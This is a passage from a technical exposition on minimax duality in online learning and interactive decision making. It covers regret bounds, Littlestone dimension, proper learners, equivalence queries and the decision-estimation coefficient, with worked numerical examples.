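Each E is an expectation over the learner's draw in that round. The learner announces first in every round, so V_T is the T-round version of the upper value. The class is learnable online if V_T/T tends to zero.

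We can evaluate such an expression by starting with the last round. Take the class with only two hypotheses, "always 0" and "always 1", and let T = 2. If the first label was 1, the learner should predict 1 in the second round. The learner then has no loss if the second label is 1, and a loss of 1 if it is 0, but in that case the better hypothesis's total loss also rises from 0 to 1. Either way, the second round adds nothing to the regret. The same holds, with the labels exchanged, if the first label was 0. In the first round, the learner can do no better than toss a fair coin, for an expected loss of ½, so V₂ = ½.

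### One exchange per round

In *A Stochastic View of Optimal Regret through Minimax Duality*, Abernethy, Agarwal and colleagues (2009) reversed the order of play in the nested expression. Their argument starts from the last round, where every term except the learner's current loss is already fixed or depends only on z_T, so the payoff has the form ℓ(f, z) + G(z).

1. Let the adversary answer with a distribution p_T over Z instead of a single z_T. The second mover gains nothing by randomising, so the value stays the same.
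2. Exchange the infimum over q_T and the supremum over p_T. The learner now knows p_T and can simply play the f with the smallest expected loss.
3. The result depends on the learner's earlier moves only through the losses already paid. Round T − 1 therefore has a payoff of the form ℓ(f, z) + G(z) too, with a new G, and the same two steps apply. Continue back to round 1.

This gives the dual form, in which the adversary announces a distribution at the start of every round:

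D_T = sup over p of E[ Σ inf over f of E[ℓ(f, Z_t) | Z₁, …, Z_{t−1}] − inf over f of Σ ℓ(f, Z_t) ].

Here p ranges over the joint distributions of the adversary's T moves. In the two-hypothesis example, the adversary can announce that it will choose its move by a fair coin flip in both rounds. The learner's expected loss is then ½ per round, or 1 in total. The better hypothesis loses 0 or 1 with equal probability, so the expected difference is 1 − ½ = ½, as before.

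Only the second step can fail. By weak duality, D_T ≤ V_T in every game, so any distribution the adversary announces gives a lower bound on the regret. But an upper bound on D_T gives no upper bound on V_T unless the exchange holds in every round.

The dual form compares two quantities from statistics, the sum of the smallest expected losses and the smallest total loss on the actual data. If the Z_t are independent draws from one distribution, the expected difference is never negative, because the best hypothesis in hindsight is chosen to fit the data, including its random variation. Abernethy and colleagues show that a drifting distribution can be a poor choice for the adversary. Suppose both players pick numbers in [0, 1], the loss is the distance between them, and Z_t is uniform between (t − 1)/T and t/T. The learner can play the midpoint of each interval and lose ¼ in total on average,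 while any fixed number loses about T/4 or more, so the regret is about −T/4 for large T.

The learner's best reply to a known distribution loses no more in expectation than any fixed f does, including the f that turns out best in hindsight. So D_T is at most the expected largest gap, over all f in F, between the expected and actual total loss of f. Rakhlin, Sridharan and Tewari (2010), in *Online Learning via Sequential Complexities*, bound this gap by measuring how closely the class's losses can follow random signs along a binary tree of the adversary's moves. For a 0/1 class of Littlestone dimension L, their bounds give regret of at most 2√(2LT ln(eT)). With L = 1 and T = 10,000, that is at most about 904 more mistakes than the best hypothesis makes, or 9% of the rounds. Their argument shows that a learner with this regret exists but does not construct one.

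### Rounds that need no minimax theorem

In many prediction problems, the learner sees the instance x before predicting and may use any prediction rule. With labels 0 and 1, the learner's move in a round is then just the probability p of predicting 1. The adversary receives p + G(0) by choosing the label 0 and 1 − p + G(1) by choosing the label 1. The learner makes the two equal with

p = ½ + ½(G(1) − G(0)),

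which lies between 0 and 1, because changing one label in the record changes the total loss of every hypothesis, and hence any later value of the game, by at most 1. The value of the round is ½ + ½(G(0) + G(1)). This is what the adversary gets by tossing a fair coin for the label, so the exchange is valid for every hypothesis class, with no topology at all.

It also follows that V_T is the largest expected value of T/2 minus the best hypothesis's number of mistakes, when the labels are fair coin tosses and the adversary may choose each instance after seeing the earlier labels. For the two constant hypotheses over 100 rounds, the rarer label appears 46.02 times on average, so V₁₀₀ = 3.98. For the integer thresholds, the adversary can use the binary search described earlier, in which some threshold always fits all the labels, so V_T = T/2. The order of play makes no difference there either,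 even though the class isn't learnable.

With k labels, the learner picks a distribution over k predictions and the adversary picks one of k labels, so von Neumann's theorem is enough. With infinitely many labels, a round resembles Guess My Number, and we need a new argument. Let w(y) be the probability that the learner gives to the label y. The adversary receives 1 − w(y) + G(y), and the learner can hold this to 1 + v if

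w(y) ≥ G(y) − v for every y.

The learner can hold the adversary to 1 + v exactly when the positive values among the numbers G(y) − v add up to at most 1. If they add up to more than 1, there is a finite set S of labels over which G(y) − v sums to more than 1. By drawing a label uniformly from S, the adversary earns at least 1 plus the average of G over S minus 1/|S|, which is more than 1 + v. So the exchange holds here too. For example, suppose G is 0.5, 0.5 and 0.2 at three labels and 0 or less at all the others. The smallest v the learner can achieve is 1/15, by giving the three labels probabilities 13/30, 13/30 and 4/30. A uniform draw from the same three labels earns the adversary at least 1 + 0.4 − 1/3 = 16/15, which equals 1 + v.

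### Committing before the instance

The exchange can fail if the learner has to announce a distribution over hypotheses before seeing x. This is the usual setting of proper online learning, in which every prediction must come from a member of the class.

For the integer thresholds, a single round of this kind has upper value 1 and lower value ½, as we saw earlier. Over T rounds, the adversary can always use the label 0 and still make the learner err with probability close to 1 in each round. A threshold above all the chosen instances makes no mistakes, so V_T = T. In the dual form, the learner can keep its error in each round to about ½, so D_T is at most T/2. The adversary can force this value by choosing instances by binary search and labelling them with fair coin flips, so D_T is exactly T/2. Assuming that the order of play can be exchanged would therefore imply that some proper learner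 has regret T/2, when the best achievable regret is actually T.

The exchange fails because the learner must commit before seeing x, not because it is restricted to the class. If the learner sees x first, it can toss a coin between a threshold above x and one below x and err half the time. If the class contains no infinite chain of thresholds, the triangle theorem guarantees that the order of play can be exchanged even when the learner commits first. The additional term G(z) doesn't affect this, because any infinite triangle would have a subsequence of the adversary's moves on which G is almost constant.

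Most of the literature handles this problem by assuming conditions under which the minimax theorem holds. Abernethy and colleagues assume that the learner's set is convex and compact, the adversary's set is compact, and the loss is bounded, continuous and convex in the learner's move. They note that convexity isn't needed if the learner randomises. Rakhlin and colleagues assume that F lies in a separable metric space (one with a countable dense subset), that the set of mixed strategies over F is compact, and that the loss is lower semicontinuous. They state the theorem itself for sets "satisfying the necessary conditions for the minimax theorem to hold". More recently, Terenin and Negrea (2025), in *An Adversarial Analysis of Thompson Sampling for Full-information Online Learning*, assumed a compact Hausdorff set of actions with a countable base and an adversary who chooses continuous functions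 on it.

Conditions of this kind exclude many 0/1 classes. If the loss is lower semicontinuous at both (x, 0) and (x, 1), then h(x) can't jump in either direction as h varies, so a compact class must contain every pointwise limit of its members. The singletons over the natural numbers converge to the all-zero function, which is not a singleton, and the thresholds converge to two constant functions that are not thresholds. The assumptions therefore rule out both classes, although the exchange fails only for the thresholds.

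### Multiplicative weights on infinite classes

A learner can also avoid the exchange and run an explicit algorithm. The starting point is Littlestone's standard optimal algorithm, for labels that fit some hypothesis in the class. It keeps the set of hypotheses that fit the labels so far. For a new instance x, it splits this set by the label each hypothesis gives x, and predicts the label whose group has the larger Littlestone dimension. If the current set has dimension d, the two groups can't both have dimension d, because placing x above a shattered tree of depth d from each group would give a shattered tree of depth d + 1. So each mistake lowers the dimension by at least one, and the algorithm makes at most L mistakes, where L is the Littlestone dimension of the class.

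When the labels fit no hypothesis, Ben-David, Pál and Shalev-Shwartz (2009) use this algorithm to build a finite list of experts, which are prediction rules that the learner can follow. For each set I of at most L rounds, one expert runs the algorithm but predicts the opposite label in the rounds of I, and treats its own predictions as the true labels. Given any hypothesis and any sequence of instances, the expert whose I contains the rounds where the algorithm would have been wrong about that hypothesis reproduces its labels exactly. There are at most (eT/L)^L experts, and multiplicative weights over them has regret at most

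√((T/2) · L · ln(eT/L)).

With L = 1 and T = 10,000 there are 10,001 experts, and the regret is at most 215. The proof of this bound doesn't use a minimax theorem and assumes only that L is finite. However, the bound contains a logarithm that the best possible regret, of order √(LT), does not, and the learner's predictions generally come from outside the class.

A grid has a similar drawback when the learner picks a point in [0, 1] and the adversary chooses a loss function with values between −β and β and slope at most λ. Restricting the learner to N evenly spaced points adds at most λT/(2N) to its regret over T rounds, and running multiplicative weights on those points adds at most 2β√((T/2) ln N). For β = 1, λ = 10 and T = 10,000, a grid of 1,000 points gives a total regret of at most 422. To keep the grid error of order √T, N has to grow with T, so ln N grows too.

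Terenin and Negrea remove this dependence for such losses, with a regret of order β√(T log(1 + λ)). Their learner has a prior over the adversary's future moves. In each round it samples loss functions for the remaining rounds from the prior, adds them to the real losses so far, and plays the point with the smallest total. Terenin and Negrea look for a prior under which every point has the same expected loss in each round. If the adversary draws its losses from this prior, all learners have the same expected regret. The prior is a strategy for the adversary in the dual form, so this regret is a lower bound on V_T. They then bound how much worse the learner can do when the real adversary departs from the prior. This proves the regret bound without exchanging the order of play, although the algorithm comes from the dual form.

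### A proper learner from a one-round theorem

The list of experts doesn't help a learner who must choose members of the class before seeing x. Rakhlin and colleagues used the dual form to show that good randomised proper learners exist under their topological assumptions. Hanneke and colleagues constructed such a learner for every class of finite Littlestone dimension L.

The argument begins with labels that fit some hypothesis h*. The learner keeps a collection of weighted subclasses, starting with the whole class at weight 1. Each subclass uses its own standard optimal algorithm to vote on the label of every instance. A labelled instance (x, y) is settled if subclasses holding at least a share 1 − ε/8 of the total weight vote for y.

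- **Some distribution over the class errs with probability at most ε on every settled instance.** The learner announces such a distribution. If it then errs with probability above ε on the actual (x, y), at least a share ε/8 of the weight must have voted for the wrong label. The learner multiplies the weight of those subclasses by ε/8 and removes every hypothesis that is wrong about x.
- **No such distribution exists.** By the minimax theorem there is a distribution over settled instances under which every hypothesis errs noticeably often. From it the learner gets a list of m settled instances such that every hypothesis is wrong on more than a share ε/4 of them. It splits each subclass into m parts, where part j contains the hypotheses that are wrong on the j-th instance, and multiplies a part's weight by ε/8 if the subclass had voted for the label that the part contradicts. Then it looks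 for a distribution again.

The bound comes from comparing two estimates of the total weight. Whenever the learner splits the subclasses, h* survives in at least εm/4 of the m parts. Along any line of subclasses containing h*, the weight falls at most L times, because each fall is a mistake by the standard optimal algorithm. So the total weight can't become too small. But every round with error probability above ε shrinks it by a factor of about 1 − ε/8, and splitting increases it by less than the factor εm/4. The learner therefore has at most

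8L ln(8/ε) / (ε(1 − ε/8))

such rounds. For L = 1 and ε = 0.1, that is 355 rounds, however long the game lasts.

For arbitrary labels, Hanneke and colleagues run one copy of this procedure for each expert on the list, giving it that expert's labels, which always fit some hypothesis in the class. Multiplicative weights then averages the copies' distributions, and the result is again a distribution over the class. The tolerated errors add εT to the regret from the weights, and the bad rounds add a term of order (L/ε) log(1/ε). With ε = √((L/T) ln(eT/L)), the total regret is of order √(LT log(T/L)).

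This proof uses the minimax theorem only for the game in which one player names a hypothesis and the other names a settled instance. The payoffs are 0 and 1, with no term G for later rounds, so a finite Littlestone dimension is enough for the theorem to hold. Hanneke and colleagues call the algorithm constructive "to a large extent". The learner still has to find the distributions, because the theorem guarantees only that they exist.

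When the labels fit some hypothesis, this method makes of order √(LT) mistakes in expectation, up to logarithms, because ε has to balance εT against L/ε. Daskalakis and Golowich reduce this to L times a power of log T. Their learner looks for a distribution that matches the vote at every scale from 1/T to 1 at once. If 1% of the weight dissents on an instance, the error probability there must be of order 1%, and if 0.1% dissents, it must be of order 0.1%. They can also make the learner stable, so that its distribution changes by at most a chosen η between rounds, but this multiplies the loss by a factor of 1/η.

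Daskalakis and Golowich argue that the dual form can't guarantee stability, because an existence proof doesn't show how the learner's distribution changes from one round to the next. Stability matters when several learners play against each other, since each then faces slowly changing opponents. In games with 0/1 payoffs and finite Littlestone dimension, they obtain regret of order T^(1/4) for each player, up to logarithmic factors, instead of √T.

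### Removing the logarithm with finitely many experts

Alon, Ben-Eliezer and colleagues removed the logarithm from the regret bound for 0/1 labels in 2021 by working with the dual form. Ashkezari and Ben-David (2026), in *Optimal Multiclass Online Regret with Arbitrary Label Spaces*, do the same for any set of labels, finite or infinite. Their Littlestone dimension d is defined using binary trees in which the two branches below a node carry any two different labels. The learner sees x_t and announces probabilities for the labels, and its loss is 1 minus the probability it gave the correct label.

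The class of losses, which records only whether each hypothesis is right, can have infinite Littlestone dimension even when d = 1, so we can't apply the 0/1 result to it directly. Ashkezari and Ben-David start instead from experts that Hanneke and others introduced in 2023. For each set I of at most d rounds, one expert runs the standard optimal algorithm but learns the true label only in the rounds of I. For every hypothesis h and every sequence, some expert is wrong in at most d of the rounds where h is right. Multiplicative weights over these experts therefore has regret of order √(dT log(eT/d)), however many labels there are.

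The rest of the proof removes the logarithm.

1. **Put a prior on the experts.** Choose a whole number m and give the expert for I a probability proportional to m^(−|I|). To see how much of this prior suits a given h, run the standard optimal algorithm without updates until it has m deficits, pick one of the m at random, update there and start counting again. Stop when fewer than m deficits remain. Each update lowers the dimension, so there are at most d updates and at most dm deficits. This random procedure ends at the expert for I with probability m^(−|I|), and these probabilities add up to 1, so the experts it can reach hold a fair share of the prior. For every s between d and T, a suitable m gives the experts with a deficit of at most s a total probability of at least (s/(2eT))^d.
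2. **Restrict the learner to mixtures of experts.** The learner can only do worse, so a regret bound for the restricted game also holds for the original. The mixtures of finitely many experts form a compact convex set, the adversary's distributions over finitely many labels form a convex set, and the payoff is continuous and linear in each. Sion's theorem therefore applies in every round, with no assumption about the class or the labels.
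3. **Solve the dual game.** The adversary announces x_t and a label distribution, and the learner replies with the expert most likely to be right. Let b_t be that expert's probability of being right. The value of the game is the largest expected amount by which the best hypothesis's number of correct labels exceeds Σ b_t.
4. **Compare hypotheses with experts.** No expert's expected number of correct labels exceeds Σ b_t, so an expert can get ahead of Σ b_t only by luck. A hypothesis h can get ahead by at most the luck of an expert plus that expert's deficit relative to h. If we use an expert with deficit d and allow for the luckiest expert on the whole list, the logarithm comes back.
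5. **Approach each hypothesis in stages.** Take experts with deficits of at most T, T/4, T/16 and so on down to about d. The luck of the last expert is the luck of the first plus the differences between neighbours. Two experts that are right in nearly the same rounds have nearly the same luck, and at the coarse stages the prior from step 1 already gives suitable experts a large probability. The main contribution of stage j is of order √(dT) · √j / 2^j, and these add up to a constant times √(dT).

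The dual form closes a gap in step 5. A small deficit doesn't make an expert similar to h, because the expert may be right in many rounds where h is wrong. But an expert can't be far ahead of Σ b_t except by luck, so if it is right much more often than h, then h is behind Σ b_t and can't determine the regret. The expert's extra correct predictions are therefore also limited for any h that can determine the regret.

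The resulting regret is of order √(dT) whenever T ≥ d, which matches the known lower bound. According to Ashkezari and Ben-David, this removes the need for a minimax assumption made in the 2023 paper. After every history, their learner plays the mixture that minimises the value of the remaining game, and the bound holds for every sequence of instances and labels. The method is hardly practical, because finding the mixture means solving that game. Restricting the learner to finitely many experts is a convenience, because the earlier argument for infinitely many labels would also justify exchanging the order of play for an unrestricted learner.

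### Learning from counterexamples

The commitment problem also arises in a model that Dana Angluin introduced in 1988. The learner proposes a hypothesis from a class that contains an unknown target. The environment either accepts the proposal or returns a counterexample, an instance that the proposal labels incorrectly, along with the correct label. Braverman, Livni and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Equivalence Queries, Revisited*, count how many proposals the learner needs.

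If the environment can choose any counterexample, even the singletons over n points require n − 1 proposals, because it can always return the point the learner named, with the label 0. Braverman and colleagues therefore consider symmetric environments, which choose counterexamples the same way if the proposal and the target are swapped. For example, the environment might return a random point of disagreement or the smallest one.

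For a finite class, let V be the set of hypotheses that fit all the counterexamples so far, and let d be its Littlestone dimension. The learner picks h from V, the adversary picks the target c from V, and the payoff u(c, h) is the probability that the next counterexample leaves the dimension at d. For any counterexample x, the hypotheses that agree with h at x and those that agree with c at x can't both have dimension d. By symmetry,

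u(c, h) + u(h, c) ≤ 1.

If the adversary announces a distribution q over targets first, the learner can draw h from the same q, and the payoff is at most ½ by the inequality. By von Neumann's theorem, the learner therefore has a single distribution that guarantees this bound against every target. Each proposal then lowers the dimension with probability at least ½. If E(k) is the expected number of proposals from dimension k, then E(k) ≤ 1 + ½E(k) + ½E(k − 1), so E(k) ≤ E(k − 1) + 2. The learner therefore needs at most 2d + 1 proposals in expectation. In some symmetric environments, every learner needs at least d/2.

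This bound doesn't extend to infinite classes, even though it doesn't depend on the size of the class. It fails for the singletons over the natural numbers, which have Littlestone dimension 1, when the environment returns the smallest point where the proposal and the target disagree. Suppose the learner names n and the target is c. If n < c, the counterexample is n with the label 0, which eliminates one hypothesis and leaves the dimension at 1. If n > c, the counterexample is c with the label 1, which reveals the target. The learner wants the larger number, so this is the larger number game, and no distribution over proposals works against every target.

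Random counterexamples cause the same problem. Suppose the environment draws points n with probability 2^(−n) until it finds a disagreement. If the learner names 10 and the target is 20, the counterexample is 10 with probability 1024/1025, and the learner learns only that the target isn't 10. For any learner and any k, the expected number of proposals exceeds k if the target is large enough. For every finite set of singletons, however, some learner needs at most 3 proposals in expectation.

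For random counterexamples in finite classes, Braverman and colleagues also give an argument that replaces the minimax theorem and yields a deterministic learner. The learner scores each h in V by the probability that labeling a random x with h(x) leaves the dimension at d, then proposes the h with the highest score. This h scores at least as high as the target c. Points where h and c agree add equally to both scores, so on the points where they disagree, h's label must keep the dimension at d at least as often as c's does. The two labels can't both do so at the same point, so on a random counterexample c's label keeps the dimension at d with probability at most ½, and the dimension falls with probability at least ½.

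This argument needs a hypothesis with the highest score, and the infinite class of singletons may not have one. Under the distribution that gives n probability 2^(−n), the singleton at n has score 1 − 2^(−n), which keeps rising with n. A hypothesis with a score close to the supremum still gives a guarantee, though a weaker one. If the score of h is within δ of the supremum and h disagrees with the target on a random point with probability D, the same comparison shows that the dimension stays at d with probability at most ½ + δ/(2D). To find a hypothesis with an error probability below γ, the learner can take δ = γ/2. Each proposal with an error probability of at least γ then lowers the dimension with probability at least ¼, so the expected number of such proposals is at most 4d, even in an infinite class.

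Braverman and colleagues suggest a related measure for environments that go through a fixed sequence of instances and return the first disagreement. It counts the proposals needed until the counterexample lies at position n or later, and they find that order d proposals are enough for every n. Only the first n instances matter, and 0/1 hypotheses can label those in at most 2^n ways, so the game is finite again. On the singletons, the learner can reach the goal by naming n and no longer has to name a number larger than every possible target.

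## Worst case against average case: dual forms over priors

In the last section, the adversary could choose a new instance in every round. In statistics, and in much of the theory of learning by trial and error, nature picks a model of the world only once, and the learner picks a procedure without knowing the model. As before, nature is player 1 and a prior is its mixed strategy, so a learner who knows the prior is solving the dual form of the problem.

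### What a prior proves

Let R(d, θ) be the expected loss of the procedure d under the model θ. The Bayes risk of a prior μ is the smallest average loss that a learner who knows μ can achieve:

r(μ) = inf over d of the average of R(d, θ), with θ drawn from μ.

The lower value is the supremum of r(μ) over all priors μ, and a prior that attains it is called least favourable. The upper value, which statisticians call the minimax risk, is the infimum over d of the worst-case loss, sup_θ R(d, θ).

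By weak duality, r(μ) is a lower bound on the worst-case loss of every procedure for any prior μ, though a badly chosen prior gives a weak bound. Computer scientists call this inequality Yao's principle and use it to prove limits on online algorithms, which must act on each part of an input before seeing the rest. To show that no randomised algorithm stays within a factor α of the best possible cost, it is enough to find one distribution over inputs on which every deterministic algorithm does worse (Kesselheim, Molinaro and colleagues, 2026, *Online Algorithms via Minimax and Posterior Matching*).

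Upper bounds need the minimax equality. Suppose that for every prior some procedure has average loss at most c. The procedure may differ from prior to prior, so we need the equality to get a single procedure with loss at most c, or as close to c as we like, under every model.

### The normal mean

Sometimes we can verify the equality directly. Suppose the learner observes one number X from a normal distribution with unknown mean θ and variance 1, and has to estimate θ under squared error loss. If the learner's estimate is X, the expected loss is 1 for every θ, so the upper value is at most 1.

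Now let nature draw θ from N(0, τ²), the normal distribution with mean 0 and variance τ². The estimate cX has average loss

(1 − c)²τ² + c²,

which is smallest at c = τ²/(1 + τ²). With this c, the estimate is also the average of θ given X, so no other estimate does better. The Bayes risk is τ²/(1 + τ²), which is 0.5 for τ = 1, 0.9 for τ = 3 and 0.99 for τ = 10. It tends to 1 as τ grows, so the lower value is at least 1, and by weak duality both values are 1. None of the compactness theorems covers this game, since θ can be any real number and the loss is unbounded.

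No prior attains the value. Let g be the probability density of X when nature draws θ from a prior μ. The learner's best estimate is X + g′(X)/g(X), and the Bayes risk is 1 minus the average of (g′(X)/g(X))². It could equal 1 only if g were constant, but no probability density on the whole line is constant. So the learner has an optimal strategy and nature has only near-optimal ones, the reverse of the situation in Guess My Number. (A nonstandard prior with an infinite τ comes infinitely close to 1.)

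If the learner knows that θ lies between −1 and 1, the set of models is compact and a least favourable prior exists. It puts probability 1/2 on each of −1 and 1. The learner's best reply is the estimate tanh(X), whose expected loss is 0.450 at both ends of the interval and smaller in between. The prior therefore guarantees nature an expected loss of at least 0.450, which is also the most nature can get against tanh(X).

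### The decision-estimation coefficient

Bayesian reasoning is especially useful when the learner's decisions determine what it finds out. In an A-armed bandit, the learner chooses one of A options in each round and sees only that option's reward. A model f gives the average reward f(π) of each decision π. The learner's regret in a round is f(π_f) − f(π), where π_f is the best decision under f.

Foster, Kakade and colleagues (2021), in *The Statistical Complexity of Interactive Decision Making*, measure the difficulty of such problems with the decision-estimation coefficient. The version for bandits with squared error is the simplest. Suppose the learner has an estimate f̂ of the rewards and knows that the true f belongs to a class F. The coefficient is the upper value of a one-round game in which nature picks f, the learner picks a decision, and nature receives the learner's regret minus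 a penalty:

dec_γ(F, f̂) = inf over p of sup over f in F of E[ f(π_f) − f(π) − γ(f(π) − f̂(π))² ],

where the learner draws π from p. The penalty means that nature gains little by choosing an f that the learner would immediately recognise as different from its estimate. The constant γ > 0 sets the price of being recognised.

In each round, let the learner update f̂ from the rewards so far and play a distribution p that attains the infimum. Its expected regret in that round is then at most dec_γ(F, f̂) plus γ times the expected squared error of f̂ at the chosen decision. Adding up T rounds gives

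regret ≤ T · (largest coefficient over all estimates) + γ · (total squared error).

An ordinary prediction method controls the squared error. For a finite class of n reward functions, a form of multiplicative weights keeps its total at order ln n. The coefficient measures the remaining difficulty, which is the need to explore. Foster and colleagues define it for general problems with the Hellinger distance, which compares whole distributions of rewards and other observations instead of average rewards. They prove that a version restricted to models near the estimate also gives a lower bound on every algorithm's regret.

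### The bound through the dual

The dual form of the coefficient lets nature announce a prior μ over F first:

sup over μ of inf over p of E[ f(π_f) − f(π) − γ(f(π) − f̂(π))² ],

where nature draws f from μ and the learner independently draws π from p. Foster and Rakhlin (2023), in *Foundations of Reinforcement Learning and Interactive Decision Making*, prove that this is at most A/(4γ) when there are A decisions. Their learner answers a prior by probability matching, which means that it chooses each decision with the probability that it is the best one under μ.

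1. Let p(π) be the prior probability that π is best, and let f̄(π) be the average of f(π) under μ. The learner's decision and the best decision π_f have the same distribution p, so the expected regret is the average of f(π_f) − f̄(π_f). This equals Σ p(π)g(π), where g(π) is the amount by which the average of f(π) rises once we know that π is best.
2. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, Σ p(π)g(π) ≤ √(A · Σ p(π)²g(π)²).
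3. With probability p(π), the decision π is best, and f(π) then differs from f̄(π) by g(π) on average. The variance of f(π) is therefore at least p(π)g(π)². If V is the average variance of f(π) at the learner's decision, then Σ p(π)²g(π)² ≤ V, and the expected regret is at most √(AV).
4. Let I be the average of (f(π) − f̂(π))². The mean squared distance to any fixed number is at least the variance, so I ≥ V. Nature's payoff is at most √(AI) − γI, which is largest at I = A/(4γ²), where it equals A/(4γ).

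The probability-matching distribution depends on the prior μ, so the proof gives a different p for each prior but no single p that works against every f. When the number of decisions is finite, Peck's theorem provides such a p for any class F. With A decisions, T rounds and the best choice of γ, the regret is then at most √(AT · E), where E bounds the total squared error. For 10 decisions, 10,000 rounds and E = 9, the bound is 949, or about 0.09 per round.

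### The same bound without an exchange

For this game we can also find the learner's strategy directly. Fix p, and suppose nature wants the decision a to be the best one. A short calculation with derivatives shows that nature should set f(π) = f̂(π) − 1/(2γ) at every decision and then add 1/(2γp(a)) at a. Its payoff is

f̂(a) − Σ p(π)f̂(π) + 1/(4γp(a)) − 1/(4γ).

Nature will choose the a that makes this largest, so the learner should make it the same for every a. This requires

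p(a) = 1/(λ + 4γ · gap(a)),

where gap(a) is the difference between the highest estimate and f̂(a), and λ is the number between 1 and A that makes the probabilities add up to 1. Under this rule, inverse gap weighting, the common payoff is exactly (A − 1)/(4γ). It is slightly better than the bound from the dual, and it comes with an algorithm that needs only a few operations per decision in each round. Foster and Rakhlin report that Uber and Expedia have used it.

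Suppose there are two decisions with estimated rewards 0.65 and 0.5, and γ = 6.25. Then λ = 1.25, and the learner chooses the first decision with probability 0.8 and the second with probability 0.2. Nature's two best reward functions are (0.67, 0.42), under which the first decision is better, and (0.57, 0.82), under which the second is.

| Learner's decision | f = (0.67, 0.42) | f = (0.57, 0.82) |
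|---|---|---|
| First | −0.0025 | 0.21 |
| Second | 0.21 | −0.64 |

With odds of 0.8 and 0.2, the learner's expected loss is 0.04 in either column, which is (A − 1)/(4γ). The table is symmetric, so if nature draws the columns with the same odds, the expected loss is also 0.04 for either decision, and this prior is therefore least favourable. When F contains every reward function, the construction works for any number of decisions and any estimates. Nature draws a from the learner's p and then chooses the f that is best for nature given a. Probability matching against this prior reproduces inverse gap weighting, which may explain why Foster and colleagues describe the rule as "a frequentist counterpart to posterior sampling".

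The exchange is more useful when F has structure and no such formula is available, or when the class of models is large. A Bayesian learner can group models that have the same best decision, so the estimation term in its regret bound depends on the number of decisions instead of the number of models. For A-armed bandits, Foster and colleagues get regret of order √(AT log A) this way, while their first explicit algorithm has regret of order A√(T log T). They note that a more careful analysis gives the explicit algorithm the smaller rate too.

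### What the exchange assumes

Foster and Rakhlin prove that the coefficient equals its dual when F and the set of decisions are finite, "or more generally under the regularity conditions of the minimax theorem". The 2021 paper claims that, over the whole T-round problem, worst-case regret equals the largest Bayesian regret under any prior "whenever the prerequisites for Sion's minimax theorem are satisfied". The Bayesian regret for a prior is the smallest average regret achievable under it. The formal statement requires finitely many decisions, bounded rewards and countably many possible outcomes under each model, though Foster and colleagues expect much weaker conditions to be enough. One of their theorems on which classes are learnable assumes the equality.

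Conditions described as "mild regularity conditions" can be restrictive. Suppose that in each of T rounds the learner chooses a positive integer and receives 1 if it is at least an unknown number s, and 0 otherwise. This is the larger number game as a bandit problem. If the learner knows the prior on s, it can choose an integer high enough to receive 1 almost every time, so the largest Bayesian regret over all priors is 0. But for any fixed procedure, the choices have a fixed distribution as long as the learner receives only zeros, so for any ε > 0 some s exceeds all T choices with probability above 1 − ε. The procedure's worst-case regret is therefore T, the largest possible.

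This cannot happen when the set of decisions is finite. A deterministic procedure is a table that lists a decision for every history, and the set of all such tables is then compact by Tychonov's theorem. With countably many outcomes under each model, the expected regret changes continuously with the table, so the minimax theorem for games with one compact side shows that the equality holds and that an optimal procedure exists. The argument treats the whole procedure as one move. The round-by-round exchange of the last section does not apply to bandits, because it needs the learner's move to affect later rounds only through the loss already incurred, and in a bandit problem the move also determines what the learner sees. Foster and colleagues warn that minimax theorems are "somewhat more subtle" when the learner has partial information.

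Exchanging a penalty for a hard limit can also change the value, even in well-behaved problems. *Tight Guarantees for Interactive Decision Making with the Decision-Estimation Coefficient* (Foster, Golowich and Han, 2023) replaces the penalty with a hard limit, so that nature may choose only models within a certain average distance of the estimate. The new coefficient gives tighter bounds on regret. It is never larger than what we get from the penalised version with the best γ, and it can be smaller. For example, fix the learner's distribution and let nature choose between a model with regret 0 at distance 0 and a model with regret 1 at distance 1. If the limit is 0.1, nature must choose the first model and gets 0. If its payoff is instead the regret minus γ times (distance − 0.1), it gets max(0, 1 − γ) + 0.1γ, which is never less than 0.1. Nature could also get 0.1 under the hard limit if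 it could choose the second model with probability 0.1 and meet the limit only on average, but the limit applies to each model separately.

### Compact models or compact procedures

Reinforcement learning extends bandits to problems where the learner's actions also change the state of its environment. For problems with a fixed number of steps, Bongole, Gouverneur and colleagues (2024), in *Information-Theoretic Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning based on Duality*, replace the unnamed regularity conditions with explicit ones. They assume that the models form a compact metric space and that the regret is bounded and, for each policy, continuous in the model. The worst-case regret then equals the largest Bayesian regret, even when the states and actions are continuous. They also state the result for finitely many states, actions and models, but their proof of this version uses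 only the finite number of models.

The theorem turns existing bounds on Bayesian regret into bounds on worst-case regret. Many of those bounds concern Thompson sampling, which draws a model from the learner's current beliefs in each round and acts as if that model were true. The theorem doesn't produce a policy, since a Thompson sampler needs a prior and the theorem doesn't identify which prior, if any, makes the sampler safe against every model.

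We can make the dial's set of models compact by adding a model s = ∞, in which no setting ever gives a reward, and letting 1, 2, 3, … converge to ∞. For any fixed procedure, the regret tends to T as s grows, but it is 0 under s = ∞ because there is no reward to miss. The regret is therefore discontinuous at s = ∞, so the continuity condition fails and the theorem does not apply.

Kesselheim and colleagues assume compactness on the learner's side and allow any set of inputs. Their theorem, published in August 2026, concerns randomised online algorithms whose expected cost on an input is at most α times the best cost in hindsight plus a constant β. If for every prior with finite support some algorithm meets this bound on average, then a single algorithm meets it on every input. The theorem assumes a fixed number of steps, a compact metric space of actions at each step, a compact set of permitted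 action sequences for each input and a cost that is continuous in the actions.

1. **The set of algorithms is compact.** An algorithm assigns to each input a probability distribution over action sequences. If two inputs agree up to step t, the first t actions must have the same distribution under both, since the algorithm can't see the future. The distributions for each input form a compact set, so the product over all inputs is compact, and the restrictions about the future define a closed subset.
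2. **The result holds for any finite list of k inputs.** Record for each algorithm the k amounts by which its expected costs exceed the target. These lists of numbers form a compact convex set. The hypothesis says that for every weighting of the inputs, some algorithm has an average excess of at most 0. By von Neumann's theorem, one algorithm has an excess of at most 0 on all k inputs.
3. **Compactness extends it to all inputs.** The algorithms that meet the target on a given input form a closed set, so the last step of the one-sided proof from the section on topology applies.

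The proof shows that the algorithm exists but doesn't construct it.

In return, the designer only has to find a good algorithm for a known prior. Suppose that elements arrive one at a time and the learner holds a fraction of each of m sets, which it can raise but never lower. When an element arrives, the fractions of the sets that contain it must add up to at least 1. The learner wants to minimize the final sum of all m fractions. Assume that a total of 1 would always have been enough in hindsight. After each arrival, the learner uses the prior to compute the expected fraction of each set in the best hindsight solution, given the elements seen so far, and it holds the highest value that this expectation has reached.

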